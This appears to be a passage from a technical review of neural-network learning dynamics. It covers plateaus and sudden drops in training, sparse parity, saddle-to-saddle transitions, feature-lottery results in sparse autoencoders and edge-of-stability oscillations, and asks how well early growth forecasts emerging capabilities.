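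While m is small, it grows at a rate proportional to m^(k−1). This is the chain's equation with k in place of r, although the power comes from the target rather than the network's depth. Ben Arous and colleagues derived that the number of examples needed is of order N for k = 1, N log N for k = 2 and N^(k−1) for k ≥ 3, apart from logarithmic factors. In 3,000 dimensions, that is about 3,000, 24,000 and 9 million examples for k = 1, 2 and 3.

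A rough calculation shows why the last figure is so high. With a learning rate of δ/N, one example raises m by about (δ/N)m^(k−1) and adds random noise of order δ/N. For k ≥ 3, growth from the initial overlap of 1/√N takes about N^(k/2)/δ examples. Over M examples the noise adds up to about δ√M/N, which must not exceed that initial overlap. So δ can be at most √(N/M), and substituting this into M = N^(k/2)/δ gives M = N^(k−1). When the signal is this weak, sampling noise forces training to take much smaller steps, whereas it barely alters the plateaus of the deep linear networks that Corlouer and colleagues studied.

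The learner uses almost all its examples to find a measurable overlap. After that, it needs only about N more, whatever the exponent. Ben Arous and colleagues illustrated this with x² and x³ − 3x in 3,000 dimensions. Runs from random starts left the plateau at different times. When the overlap started at 0.5, the learner learned both functions quickly, and all the runs stayed close to the curve predicted from the average loss. The theory therefore predicts the shape of the drop better than it predicts when the drop will happen in a single run.

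An early escape does not guarantee a correct solution, either. Ben Arous and colleagues give an example in which the learner fits a slightly wrong function, which makes the average loss −m² + m⁴ plus a constant. The exponent is 2 and the escape is fast, but training then stays at m = 0.71, where the loss is lowest.

### Leaps between components

When a target depends on several inputs at once, as many do, the onset of one component can depend on whether the network has already learned another. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this dependence with a quantity they call the leap. In the simplest case, the input consists of d independent random bits, each +1 or −1, and the target is a sum of products of a few of these bits. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any product adds to those already used, when the products are ordered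 to make that number as small as possible.

According to Abbe and colleagues, training on fresh examples takes about d^(leap−1) steps, or about d steps if the leap is 1. The table uses d = 100 input bits and omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Target | Leap | Steps for d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1 | 100 |
| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2 | 100 |
| z₁z₂z₃ | 3 | 10,000 |
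| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 1,000,000 |

The product of four bits occurs in three of these targets, but the training needed to learn it differs by a factor of 10,000. When the product appears on its own, the network has to find all four bits at once. When the target also includes the simpler products, the network first learns z₁, which gives it a usable signal about z₂, and so on. An analyst who examined only the initial gradient would see a strong signal for z₁ and almost none for the four-bit product, and could easily predict that the network would learn the product much later than it does. The analyst therefore has to repeat the analysis on each plateau.

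Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 300 hidden units on 100-bit inputs. The target had four products, which added 1, 4, 4 and 5 new bits in turn. The loss fell four times, after plateaus of roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ training steps, as the formula implies. The general formula is still a conjecture, which allows the formula to fail at exceptional coefficients. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs, a restricted class of targets and a modified procedure that trains the layers separately. They proved the sequence of plateaus only for leaps that grow during training.

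### Parity and hidden progress

A sparse parity is the product of k bits out of n, where the learner does not know which k. For k = 3, the target could be y = x₁x₂x₃. Among functions of k bits, sparse parities have the largest possible leap.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Answer x₁x₂x₃ | Guess x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + | + |
| + | + | − | − | + |
| + | − | + | − | − |
| + | − | − | + | − |
| − | + | + | − | − |
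| − | + | − | + | − |
| − | − | + | + | + |
| − | − | − | − | + |

The guess x₁x₂ contains two of the three correct bits, but it matches the answer in only four of eight cases, no better than chance. The guess x₁ also matches in four. Every other choice except the complete set matches half the time too, including choices that use bits from elsewhere in the input. Because only the complete set correlates with the answer, a learner that tests subsets can't tell a partly correct one from a wrong one.

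With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible subsets. About 15 examples contain enough information to single out the right one, because each example rules out about half of those that remain. A method that can only measure noisy correlations needs on the order of n^k measurements.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network, including two-layer networks and small transformers, on this task with up to 30 bits and k up to 4. For every standard configuration, they found a learning rate at which at least a fifth of the runs solved the task within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew as a power of n, with a larger exponent for larger k. In almost all architectures, the error stayed near 50 percent for a long time and then dropped fast. They also proved that, for an idealised network, the error under gradient flow is at least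 49 percent for nearly all the time before convergence.

In a million trials, Barak and colleagues saw no run succeed almost at once, as some should if training were a random search that eventually gets lucky. Runs that shared their initial weights but drew different examples also finished at similar times, so most of the variation in finishing time seems to come from the initial weights.

The network can make progress because its gradient weakly distinguishes relevant bits from irrelevant ones. The gradient of a weight on bit xᵢ depends on the average of y·xᵢ multiplied by a function of the hidden unit's total input. For a relevant bit, y·x₁ = x₂x₃ is a product of two bits, while for an irrelevant bit, y·x₄ = x₁x₂x₃x₄ is a product of four. A hidden unit with random weights correlates more strongly with products of fewer bits. Abbe and colleagues estimate that the gradient is of order 1/n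 for relevant bits and 1/n² for irrelevant ones, or roughly 0.02 and 0.0004 for n = 50 bits.

Both numbers are small, but their difference has the same sign step after step, so the weights on the relevant bits grow faster than the others while the network's answers are still no better than chance. Barak and colleagues call this hidden progress and report quantities that reveal it while the loss and error stay flat. Parity learning therefore has a precursor, even though identifying only some of the relevant bits doesn't improve accuracy.

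Whether the rise is abrupt depends on the network as well as the task. In two-layer networks with 100 or 1,000 hidden units that raise their total input to the k-th power, the error fell steadily from the start. Extrapolating the timing from small cases is also risky, because Barak and colleagues found that for larger n the number of steps grows faster than the power law fitted to small n.

### Reusing examples

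The step counts of Ben Arous and colleagues and of Abbe and colleagues assume that training uses each example only once. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that repeated passes over the same data would lower the number of examples needed from about d^(leap−1) to about d^(leap/2), with a minimum of about d in both cases. For a leap of 4 and d = 100 bits, the number would fall from about a million to about 10,000. Citing earlier work, Dong (2026) notes in *The Kinetics of Training* that reusing batches can get around the leap barrier altogether.

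The target y = x³ − 3x shows how this can happen. In a single step on a fresh example, the part of the update that carries information about the target is proportional to y, so only correlations with y can guide the weights. A second step on the same example starts from weights that have already moved in proportion to y, so its update contains a term in y². The information exponent is 3 for y but 2 for y², because y² is correlated with x². In 3,000 dimensions, learning takes about 9 million examples with an exponent of 3 and about 24,000 with an exponent of 2.

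This approach does not help with parity. The parity of the bits is always +1 or −1, so y² equals 1 for every example and contains no information about which bits matter.

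## Do the directions that grow first decide the final network?

As with stripes and hexagons in a heated fluid, components with the same linear growth rate can end up very different in size. Two equations for a single quantity x show by how much:

dx/dt = μx − x³ and dx/dt = μx + x³ − x⁵.

Both equations have a stationary state at x = 0, and near it x grows at rate μ. In the first equation, x settles at √μ, which is small when μ is just above zero. In the second, the cubic term speeds up the growth, and x keeps rising until the fifth-power term stops it near 1, however small μ is. The table shows solutions of both equations starting from x = 0.001 with μ = 0.01.

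| Time | μx − x³ | μx + x³ − x⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0074 | 0.0074 |
| 300 | 0.0197 | 0.0205 |
| 400 | 0.048 | 0.065 |
| 500 | 0.083 | 1.005 |
| Final value | 0.100 | 1.005 |

At t = 200 the two values differ by half a percent, but the final values differ by a factor of ten. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of stationary states. As μ passes zero, the first equation has a gradual bifurcation and the second has a jump-like one.

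In the jump-like case, x can also grow when μ is negative. With μ = −0.1, a small x shrinks back to zero, as the linear analysis predicts, but an x that starts above 0.34 grows to 0.94. A weight penalty can make this happen in a network. If the chain of three weights from the previous section has a penalty of 0.1 and all its weights have size w, they follow dw/dt = −0.1w + w² − w⁵. The linear growth rate is −0.1 whatever the starting size, but weights that start at 0.09 decay to zero, while weights that start at 0.11 grow to 0.96.

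A pattern can also grow just as the linear analysis predicts and later disappear. When an even mixture of two liquids cools enough to separate, small differences in composition start to grow. In the standard model, with suitable units, a ripple of wavelength 2π/k grows at rate k² − k⁴. The fastest-growing ripple has a wavelength of about 8.9, which sets the spacing of the first regions. Boundaries between regions add energy, so large regions then grow while small ones shrink and vanish. If the material moves by diffusion, the typical region becomes ten times as wide when the elapsed time increases a thousandfold. This coarsening ends with one region of each liquid, and the original spacing is lost.

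### When early growth carries over

Early growth has a more lasting effect in some networks because a wide network can get into states where it behaves like a narrow one. Suppose a network with one hidden unit has trained until its loss can fall no further, so its gradients are all zero. A network with two hidden units can compute the same function if both units have the first unit's incoming weights and its outgoing weight is split between them, say 30 percent to 70. Each gradient in the wider network is then equal or proportional to one in the narrow network, so the wider network is stationary too. The same holds if the first unit is left unchanged and the extra unit's weights are all zero.

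Zhang and colleagues call these states embedded fixed points. They credit Fukumizu and Amari with finding both constructions in 2000, and extend the constructions to convolutional networks, where a unit is a kernel, and to attention, where a unit is a head. They also find larger families of such points for linear units and for rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their total input when it is positive and zero otherwise.

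On its second plateau, the network in the two-output linear example computes 1.5(x₁ + x₂) for both outputs. No network with a single hidden unit can do better, so this solution is a stationary point at any width. With two or more units it is a saddle, because the network can still learn how the outputs differ.

Between saddles, training can follow an invariant manifold, a set of weight configurations that gradient flow never leaves. If two hidden units have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical. A unit with zero weights keeps them at zero if it then outputs zero for every input. Two ReLU units with proportional weights stay proportional, and in a linear network any linear relation between units persists. Each of these constraints lowers the network's effective width by one. For example, two identical units are equivalent to one unit with twice the outgoing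 weight.

A transition between saddles breaks one constraint. The growing component moves the network from a saddle with one effective unit onto a manifold with two effective units, and the network follows this manifold to its next stationary point. Both kinds of early growth described in the previous sections lead towards such manifolds. In linear networks, all units align with the same few directions, and in linear self-attention, one head grows while the others stay near zero.

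The onset analysis applies again at each new saddle. Zhang and colleagues show that a linear network near a later saddle approximately follows the same linear equations as at the start, except that the output directions it has already learned drop out of the input-output correlation matrix. In the two-output example, the singular value of 3 disappears once the network has learned the sum mode, and the remaining singular value of 1 sets the growth rate on the second plateau.

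Networks trained on pairs of MNIST digits fit this description. Zhang and colleagues trained linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units and tracked the singular values of the first layer's weights. One singular value rose with the first drop in the loss and another with the second, while the third stayed close to zero. By the end, two directions had grown, one for each drop, even though the networks had room for hundreds more.

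The theory does not yet guarantee this outcome. Random starting weights never lie exactly on one of these manifolds, and no one has worked out how close training must come to a manifold to reach its next saddle before drifting away. It is also unknown whether the list of stationary points is complete. If it were, the network at every plateau would be computing something a narrower network could compute. The embedded fixed points also exist in deep networks, but the analysis of growth covers only two-layer networks. Zhang and colleagues leave open which layers of a transformer would take on extra units as the solution becomes more complex.

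### Why tanh networks are different

In networks with tanh units, the right early growth is not enough to determine the final network. Tanh passes small signals through almost unchanged, so if a two-layer tanh network starts with small weights, they at first grow towards rank one, as in a linear network.

In a linear network, two units whose weights are in the ratio 2 to 1 would keep that ratio. In a tanh network the ratio drifts, because the units' responses are not proportional to their inputs when those inputs are large. Inputs of 0.01 and 0.02 produce responses in a ratio of almost 2, but inputs of 1 and 2 produce responses of 0.76 and 0.96, a ratio of 1.27. Rank-one weights therefore do not generally lie on an invariant manifold, and training need not approach the saddle with one effective unit.

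Zhang and colleagues trained a network of 50 tanh units to imitate a teacher network with two. Right after the first drop in the loss, the weights had rank one, as predicted, but the theory could not predict anything after that. They conclude that tanh networks probably do not have saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general.

Replacing tanh(z) with z·tanh(z) restores the sequence. This function is close to z² for small z, so one unit outgrows the rest, much as one head does in linear self-attention. The other units stay near zero, where an invariant manifold does exist. In a simulation with ten hidden units, one unit had large weights on the intermediate plateau and two did at the end. Forecasting later stages therefore requires checking whether the full equations preserve the pattern that early growth creates.

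### An algorithm for the whole sequence

In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin and colleagues replace gradient flow from small weights with a simpler procedure that covers the saturated regime as well. It divides the hidden units into dormant ones, with weights near zero, and active ones. The residual r(x) is the part of the target that the active units have not yet fitted. A dormant unit with output f(x) has a utility

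U = E[f(x)·r(x)],

which measures how strongly the unit's output correlates with the residual. All units start dormant, and the algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Each dormant unit turns, independently of the others, towards a direction in which its utility is highest. The residual stays fixed because dormant units are too small to affect it.
2. The first dormant unit to reach a size of 1 becomes active.
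3. The active units adjust together until the loss stops falling.
4. The new residual gives every dormant unit a new utility.

The algorithm stops when no dormant units remain or the loss has reached a local minimum. Step 1 corresponds to a plateau and step 3 to a drop. The algorithm finds the length of a plateau by adding up each dormant unit's utility over time, multiplied by the number of weight factors in the unit's output. With a starting size of 0.001, a unit becomes active when this total reaches 6.9 if its output has two factors, or 999 if it has three.

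Step 3 allows later learning to undo what came first. A diagonal linear network makes this easy to see, since it gives every input a single unit, which multiplies that input by the product of two weights. Suppose the target is y = x₁ + 0.9x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and have variance 1. A third input x₃ also has variance 1 and has a covariance of 0.6 with each of the others. The target does not depend on x₃ directly, but its covariance with x₃ is 1.14, compared with 1 for x₁ and 0.9 for x₂. The unit for x₃ therefore grows fastest. Running the algorithm by hand gives these coefficients:

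| Stage | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plateau | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second plateau | 0 | 0 | 1.14 |
| Third plateau | 0.49 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Final network | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

The linear analysis at the start correctly predicts that the network will learn to use x₃ first, but the final network does not use x₃. Up to the second plateau, x₃ is the best single substitute for the other two inputs.

Dormant units also keep their earlier growth from one plateau to the next. Suppose that, on a logarithmic scale, unit A has covered 80 percent of the way to activation when the first unit becomes active, and unit B has covered 30 percent. With the new residual, A grows at a rate of 0.2 and B at 0.5. A needs 1 more unit of time and B needs 1.4, so A activates first even though B is now growing faster. An analyst who linearised only at the new saddle, and assumed that A and B were equally small, would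 wrongly predict that B activates first.

For diagonal linear networks, Kunin and colleagues prove that the algorithm and gradient flow go through the same sequence as the starting weights shrink to zero. The proof matches their algorithm to an earlier one by Pesme and Flammarion, who had already shown that theirs describes gradient flow in this limit. Whether the match extends to two-layer networks in general is an open question.

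One conjecture is that fully connected linear networks learn one rank at a time, computing the best solution of that rank at each stage. This would determine which of the many possible saddles training approaches, and the predictions matched simulations well.

The conjecture seems to need a further condition, though. If the inputs in the two-output example have a correlation of −0.7, the difference mode grows faster than the sum mode, at rate 1.7 compared with 0.9. But the sum mode is the best rank-one solution, because it would lower the loss by 1.35 and the difference mode by only 0.85. In the exact mode equations, with a starting strength of 10⁻⁶, the difference mode reaches half its final strength at t = 4.1 and the sum mode at t = 8.3. Between those times, the network computes a rank-one solution that is not the best one.

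The algorithm also reproduces earlier results for a transformer with only linear attention layers, trained to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. The network learns the input directions one after another, starting with the direction that has the largest variance λ, because the utility of a head is proportional to λ². If the variances are 3 and 1, the utilities differ by a factor of nine. The first direction therefore grows much faster early in training, but the final network recovers both almost equally well. With 31 examples in each sequence, its formula implies that it recovers on average 93 percent of the true coefficient along the first direction and 86 percent along the second.

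Kunin and colleagues also apply the algorithm to modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. They acknowledge that the algorithm covers only two-layer networks and that loss curves in practice do not always show visible steps.

### Early growth in ReLU networks

In one small experiment, initial growth rates predict the kind of function a ReLU network finally computes. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses four examples at the corners of a square. Two opposite corners are positive and the other two negative, so no straight line can separate the classes. A third coordinate is +Δ for the positive examples and −Δ for the negative ones, so a network can use either a flat boundary based on that coordinate or a bent boundary based on the first two.

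They compared the ReLU network with two networks built from linear pathways that switch on for particular examples. One has a pathway for each class, which corresponds to the flat boundary. Within a class the two corners cancel out, so only the third coordinate drives learning. This network's growth rate is Δ/2 for targets of +1 and −1. The other network has a pathway for each example and grows at rate √(2 + Δ²)/4. The rates are equal at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82.

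Jarvis and colleagues found that a ReLU network with 128 hidden units closely followed the loss curve of whichever pathway network learned faster. At Δ = 0.5, for example, the rates of learning are 0.25 for the flat boundary and 0.375 for the bent one, so the network learns a bent boundary even though a flat one would separate the classes perfectly.

Early growth can also commit a ReLU network to a poor solution. While the weights are small, each hidden unit turns towards a direction in which its output correlates strongly with the target. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Boursier and Flammarion, among others, in which this early alignment leaves the units pointing in a few spurious directions, although reaching the lowest loss required units that point in all directions.

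This can happen with just three examples, with inputs (1, −0.5), (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) and targets 1, 0 and 1. Two ReLU units could fit these targets exactly, one responding only to the first input and the other only to the third. Suppose that a network with many units starts from very small weights, and that each unit's outgoing weight is at least as large as its incoming weights taken together. The units with positive outgoing weights turn towards (1, 0) and end up responding to all three inputs. Those with negative outgoing weights turn away until they respond to none, after which they receive no gradient.

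Since every remaining unit responds to every input, the network is now linear on these examples. Its lowest-loss output is 2/3 for every example, which leaves a third of the initial loss. Every gradient is then zero, so training stops. An onset analysis would correctly identify the direction that grows first and even the final network, but a forecaster would be wrong to take that growth as a sign that the network will succeed.

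Less is known about deeper networks. Bantzis and colleagues report a bias towards low rank in deep ReLU networks, but only for the escape from the first saddle.

### A useful direction after one step?

Even a direction that clearly reflects the target may not help the network generalise. In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) calculated how one step of gradient descent changes each layer of a very wide network. They described each layer by a table of the similarities between its responses to every pair of inputs. The step adds one component to each table, and this component is aligned with the target. Its strength in layer ℓ is proportional to ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6, which is 1 for the first layer, 5 for the second and 30 for the fourth.

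Bhandarkar and Hanin then compared how well a linear predictor with a weight penalty does on the features before and after the step. The step multiplies all the predictor's predictions by the same constant, which is at least 1. This offsets some of the shrinkage that the penalty causes but also amplifies noise.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the data. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, no combination of step size and penalty beats the best penalty with the old features. The step can help if one direction has extra variance and is also aligned with the target. If that direction has eleven times the normal variance and there are a fifth as many examples as input dimensions, their formula guarantees an improvement when the signal-to-noise ratio is between 0.13 and 0.48.

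A target-aligned direction thus appears in every layer whether or not it is useful, so its appearance alone is weak evidence that a capability will emerge. The calculation covers only one step, so it does not show how much of the direction remains after further training.

### Yang's instability criterion

Onset analyses of a network's own weights become hard as networks get larger. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, instead analyses a simpler model attached to the network. This probe models the network's hidden states z as K round clusters of equal width. It has a centre for each cluster and a precision β, which is 1 divided by the variance of a cluster. The probe does not affect the network's training.

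If all K centres sit at the average of the hidden states, the probe is at a stationary point. Yang calculated the Hessian there. For disturbances that move the centres apart along a direction in which the hidden states have variance σ², its eigenvalue is

(β/K)(1 − βσ²).

The curvature becomes negative when β exceeds 1/σ², and this happens first along the direction of largest variance. The critical precision is therefore

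β_c = 1/λmax(Cov z),

where λmax(Cov z) is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the hidden states. If that eigenvalue is 4, for instance, β_c is 0.25, and the centres start to separate once the clusters are narrower than the hidden states' own spread along that direction.

Beyond the threshold, the separation ε between centres follows dε/dt = (β − β_c)ε − αε³ plus noise, with α positive, which is the gradual bifurcation described at the start of this section. Just past the threshold, the growth rate β − β_c is close to zero, so the centres may take a long time to separate visibly. Yang uses this delay to interpret grokking.

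Both β and β_c change during training, and Yang tracks their ratio. Calculating the ratio requires no labels, which makes it attractive as a warning signal. Yang also proves that β must eventually cross β_c, but the proof assumes most of this conclusion, because it takes as given that β_c ends up below a level that β stays above.

The criterion can also be met when the hidden states don't form clusters. For a single elongated cloud of points in two dimensions, with variances of 4 and 1, the best-fitting β while the centres are together is 1 divided by the average variance, or 0.4. This is above β_c = 0.25, so the centres separate. The same would happen for any hidden states that vary more in some directions than in others. The time at which β crosses β_c also depends partly on the probe, because the experimenter chooses its starting precision and learning rate.

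The crossing can also be temporary. Yang found that β_c could overtake β again after the onset in networks that learned from images without labels. The reversal was mild on CIFAR-10 and strong on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with ten times as many classes.

### How early are features decided?

Yang's most direct test of whether early differences persist uses sparse autoencoders. These networks rewrite a language model's internal activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, will correspond to something a person can recognise. Yang trained the autoencoders for 20,000 steps on activations from the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model whose weights stayed fixed. Yang judged the features by their purity, which is how consistently a feature responds to a single part of speech, such as nouns.

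Before the onset, a feature's purity was almost unrelated to its final purity, with a correlation of about 0.03. By step 1,000, 5 percent of the way through training, the correlation between a feature's rank then and its final rank was 0.41 (± 0.04 over three runs). The tenth of features with the highest purity at step 1,000 averaged 0.82 by the end of training. The lowest tenth averaged 0.47, compared with 0.22 expected by chance.

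Yang calls this a feature lottery and describes a feature's eventual interpretability as "determined very early on". Early leaders do have an advantage on average, but with a correlation of 0.41, early rank accounts for only about 17 percent (0.41 squared) of the variation in final rank. If the two rankings are related like two correlated, normally distributed variables, the purer of two randomly chosen features at step 1,000 would also be the purer at the end about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Only a little over a quarter of the features in the top tenth at step 1,000 would still be there at the end.

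The result held for two kinds of sparse autoencoder and for dictionaries of 256 to 8,192 features, though the correlation was as low as 0.26 for some sizes. Purity is a coarse measure because there are only 15 parts of speech. Yang warns that small dictionaries may score well only because their broad features match these broad categories.

The stability analysis cannot be used to predict which features will prevail. At the threshold, all the ways of separating the centres along the leading direction have the same growth rate, just as stripes and hexagons do in a heated fluid. According to Yang, random initial differences and the cubic terms determine which one develops. To rank the features, Yang had to measure their purity after the onset, using part-of-speech labels. The correlation of 0.41 therefore shows how far early differences persist after they appear, and a forecaster could not have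 obtained the ranking from the growth rates.

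## What does the instability caused by large learning rates predict?

Finite steps can make training unstable even near a minimum, where gradient flow would come to rest. If x is the distance from the minimum along a direction with curvature λ, the gradient is λx, so a step of size η gives

x(t+1) = (1 − ηλ)x(t).

If ηλ is above 1, the step overshoots the minimum and x changes sign. If ηλ is above 2, x also ends up farther from the minimum than it started. The threshold for instability is therefore λ = 2/η.

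With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200. Along a direction with curvature 210, each step multiplies x by −1.1, so x changes sign each step and doubles in size in about seven steps. The oscillation grows fastest along the Hessian's top eigenvector, the direction with the largest curvature. Researchers call that largest curvature the sharpness.

| Curvature λ | Factor per step, η = 0.01 | Factor per step, η = 0.005 |
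|---|---|---|
| −1 (saddle) | 1.01 | 1.005 |
| 150 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 210 | −1.1 | −0.05 |

At a saddle, x keeps its sign and the loss falls as x grows, whereas in the oscillation the weights move up the sides of a valley and the loss rises. Halving the learning rate stops the oscillation almost immediately, but it only slows the escape from the saddle, which then takes twice as many steps.

### Real networks stay near the threshold

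If the loss were exactly quadratic, the oscillation would grow without limit once the sharpness passed 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) studied this instability in real networks in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. They calculated every gradient on the full training set, which removes the noise of random batches. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 tanh units and was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images.

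The sharpness tended to keep rising while it was below the threshold, an effect called progressive sharpening. At η = 0.01, it climbed to the threshold of 200. The weights then oscillated along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude, as the linear analysis predicts, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later.

But training did not diverge. The loss kept falling, with many short rises, while the sharpness stayed at or just above the threshold. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. They also found it in convolutional networks, a deep linear network and a transformer trained on text, and Simon and colleagues list it among the simple empirical laws of deep learning. When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate mid-run, raising the threshold from 200 to 300, the sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped near the new threshold.

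Avoiding this instability is rarely practical. Under gradient flow, the sharpness of one standard image network rose from about 6 to 2,228. Gradient descent would need a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps to keep sharpness below the stability threshold throughout training. At a learning rate of 0.16, where the threshold is 12.5, the network finished training in 329 steps.

In many networks, a single training run with very small steps can predict when larger learning rates will start to cause oscillation. If we measure time as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate η, runs with different learning rates follow the same path until each reaches its own threshold. This method worked for tanh networks and three standard image networks, but not for the deep linear network or the transformer. The prediction still requires the small-step run because no theory yet explains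 why the sharpness rises.

The 2/η rule is also less exact in ordinary training. With random batches, the sharpness need not settle at any fixed value, although large steps and small batches keep it lower.

### How the oscillation limits itself

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why training does not diverge. The linear analysis treats the curvature as fixed, but the third-order term of the loss describes how the curvature changes from place to place. If the weights are displaced by x along the top eigenvector u, the gradient is approximately

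∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S,

where S is the sharpness and ∇S points in the direction in which it rises fastest. The term xSu causes the oscillation and changes sign at every step. The term ½x²∇S never changes sign. Because gradient descent moves against the gradient, this term always pushes the weights towards lower sharpness, and it pushes harder as the oscillation grows.

A loss with only two weights shows the whole cycle:

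L(x, y) = ½(200 + y)x² − 10y.

This is a valley with a floor that slopes down as y increases and walls that get steeper. The curvature across it is 200 + y. With η = 0.01, gradient descent gives

x(t+1) = −(1 + 0.01y)x(t), y(t+1) = y(t) + 0.1 − 0.005x(t)².

Suppose y starts at 0 and x at 0.0045. Training then goes through four stages:

1. While x is small, y rises by 0.1 per step, and the curvature rises with it.
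2. Since y is now positive, x grows, and it grows faster as y increases. It reaches 4.5 after about 120 steps.
3. Once x is larger than about 4.5, the term 0.005x² outweighs 0.1 and y starts to fall.
4. When y drops below 0, x shrinks. Once x is small enough, y rises again and the cycle repeats.

In the continuous approximation that Damian and colleagues use, the curvature in this example peaks at about 211 and later falls to about 189. The timing of the peak depends only weakly on the starting value of x. If x started ten times smaller, it would reach 4.5 only about 20 steps later, because its growth rate keeps rising in the meantime.

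A real network has many other directions in which its loss can keep falling. Damian and colleagues show that gradient descent stays close to the path of a constrained method that lowers the loss without letting the sharpness exceed 2/η. In tests on two small image networks and a small transformer that classified sentences by sentiment, their equations accurately predicted the loss, the sharpness and the distance from the constrained path.

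However, the theory assumes progressive sharpening and allows only one unstable direction at a time. In practice, several curvatures reach the threshold one after another, and the motion then becomes much more chaotic.

### Following the average path

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid this difficulty by tracking the average path of the weights instead of every oscillation. Over many steps the term xSu averages out, but the term with x² does not. If σ² is the average of x², the weights follow what they call a central flow:

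dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S).

The sharpness is observed to stay at 2/η, so σ² must be just large enough for the oscillation to cancel progressive sharpening. In the valley example this gives σ² = 20, so the central flow replaces the repeated cycles with a steady oscillation of size 4.5. When the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the central flow is the same as gradient flow.

The same approach works for any number of unstable directions and for RMSProp, a learning rule that adjusts the step size of each weight separately. RMSProp reaches its own edge of stability over a wide range of learning rates, often earlier than gradient descent does.

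The central flow describes the saturated regime well. When a transformer was trained on a subset of CIFAR-10, its weights stayed close to the central flow but kept moving further from gradient flow. The central flow also predicted the size of the oscillations and, for several kinds of network, the smoothed loss curve. Cohen and colleagues obtained these predictions without fitting any constants.

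The oscillations can also change how fast a network learns. When Cohen and colleagues removed the sharpness term from the central flow for RMSProp, the weights moved into regions of higher curvature, where RMSProp takes smaller steps, and the loss fell more slowly. A forecast that ignores the oscillations could therefore get the timing wrong even if it describes each component correctly.

The derivation of central flows is informal, and the experiments use the full training set for every gradient. The approximation gets worse as the learning rate increases, and it is somewhat less accurate for RMSProp than for gradient descent. Simulating a central flow takes a lot of compute, so Cohen and colleagues used small networks and datasets, though they expect the results to hold at larger scales. Predicting the weights at step 5,000 requires simulating the flow up to that step.

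### Oscillation and chaos in linear networks

In *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training*, Kalra, He and Barkeshli (2025) study a two-layer linear network trained on a single example. They describe its training completely with the error and the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which they use in place of the sharpness. The smallest such network is the two-weight network with loss ½(uv − y)², where y is now the target.

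This small model has both kinds of instability. Some runs move towards the saddle at the origin, which lowers the sharpness, and then stay there for a while. The sharpness rises again as the weights grow and move away from the saddle.

For y = 2, every pair of weights with uv = 2 gives zero loss, but the sharpness of these solutions, u² + v², varies. Its minimum is 4, reached when u = v, so all the solutions are unstable if the learning rate exceeds 2/4 = 0.5. For any positive target y, the critical learning rate of this smallest network is 1/y.

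Above the critical rate, the network keeps oscillating. At η = 0.6, its output eventually alternates between 1.07 and 2.60 instead of settling at 2. Above about 0.62, each of these values splits into two. The values keep splitting as the learning rate increases, until the output becomes chaotic. Kalra and colleagues found that training diverges above about 0.8.

The oscillation also makes the two weights more equal. Gradient flow preserves u² − v², but each finite step multiplies it by 1 − η²r², where r is the error uv − y. At η = 0.6, once the output alternates between its two values, this difference shrinks by about 40 percent every two steps. The weights therefore approach u = v, where the solution is flattest.

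*Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to more layers and calculates which modes oscillate. In a network with L layers, a mode of strength s has a curvature of L·s^(2−2/L) at the flattest solution, and it keeps oscillating if the learning rate η exceeds 2 divided by that curvature. The paper's main example has three layers and modes of strength 10, 9.5 and 9.

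| Learning rate | Modes that keep oscillating |
|---|---|
| Below 0.0309 | None |
| 0.0309 to 0.0331 | 10 |
| 0.0331 to 0.0356 | 10 and 9.5 |
| Just above 0.0356 | All three |

These thresholds depend only on the target and the number of layers, and the simulations matched them. In a separate run, the network reached the edge of stability after it escaped the first saddle. The strongest modes are the first to grow from small weights and also the first to oscillate. The oscillation therefore shows which modes the network has already learned too strongly to settle at the current learning rate, but it doesn't show which modes the network will learn next.

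Kalra and colleagues found the same repeated splitting in two-layer linear networks trained on random data, but the pattern was less clear on CIFAR-10, where the sharpness spread over dense bands of values. Their one-example model is also limited because its loss only oscillates at the edge of stability, whereas a larger network can keep improving in its stable directions. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function on which training does converge, with a final sharpness just below 2/η.

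### Does any of this concern capabilities?

The instability can cause sudden changes in the loss that have little to do with new learning. Near the threshold, an oscillation of size x adds about x²/η to the loss, where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.01, an oscillation of size 0.1 adds about 1, and the loss drops by the same amount when the oscillation dies down. A forecaster who saw only that drop could mistake it for the model learning a new component.

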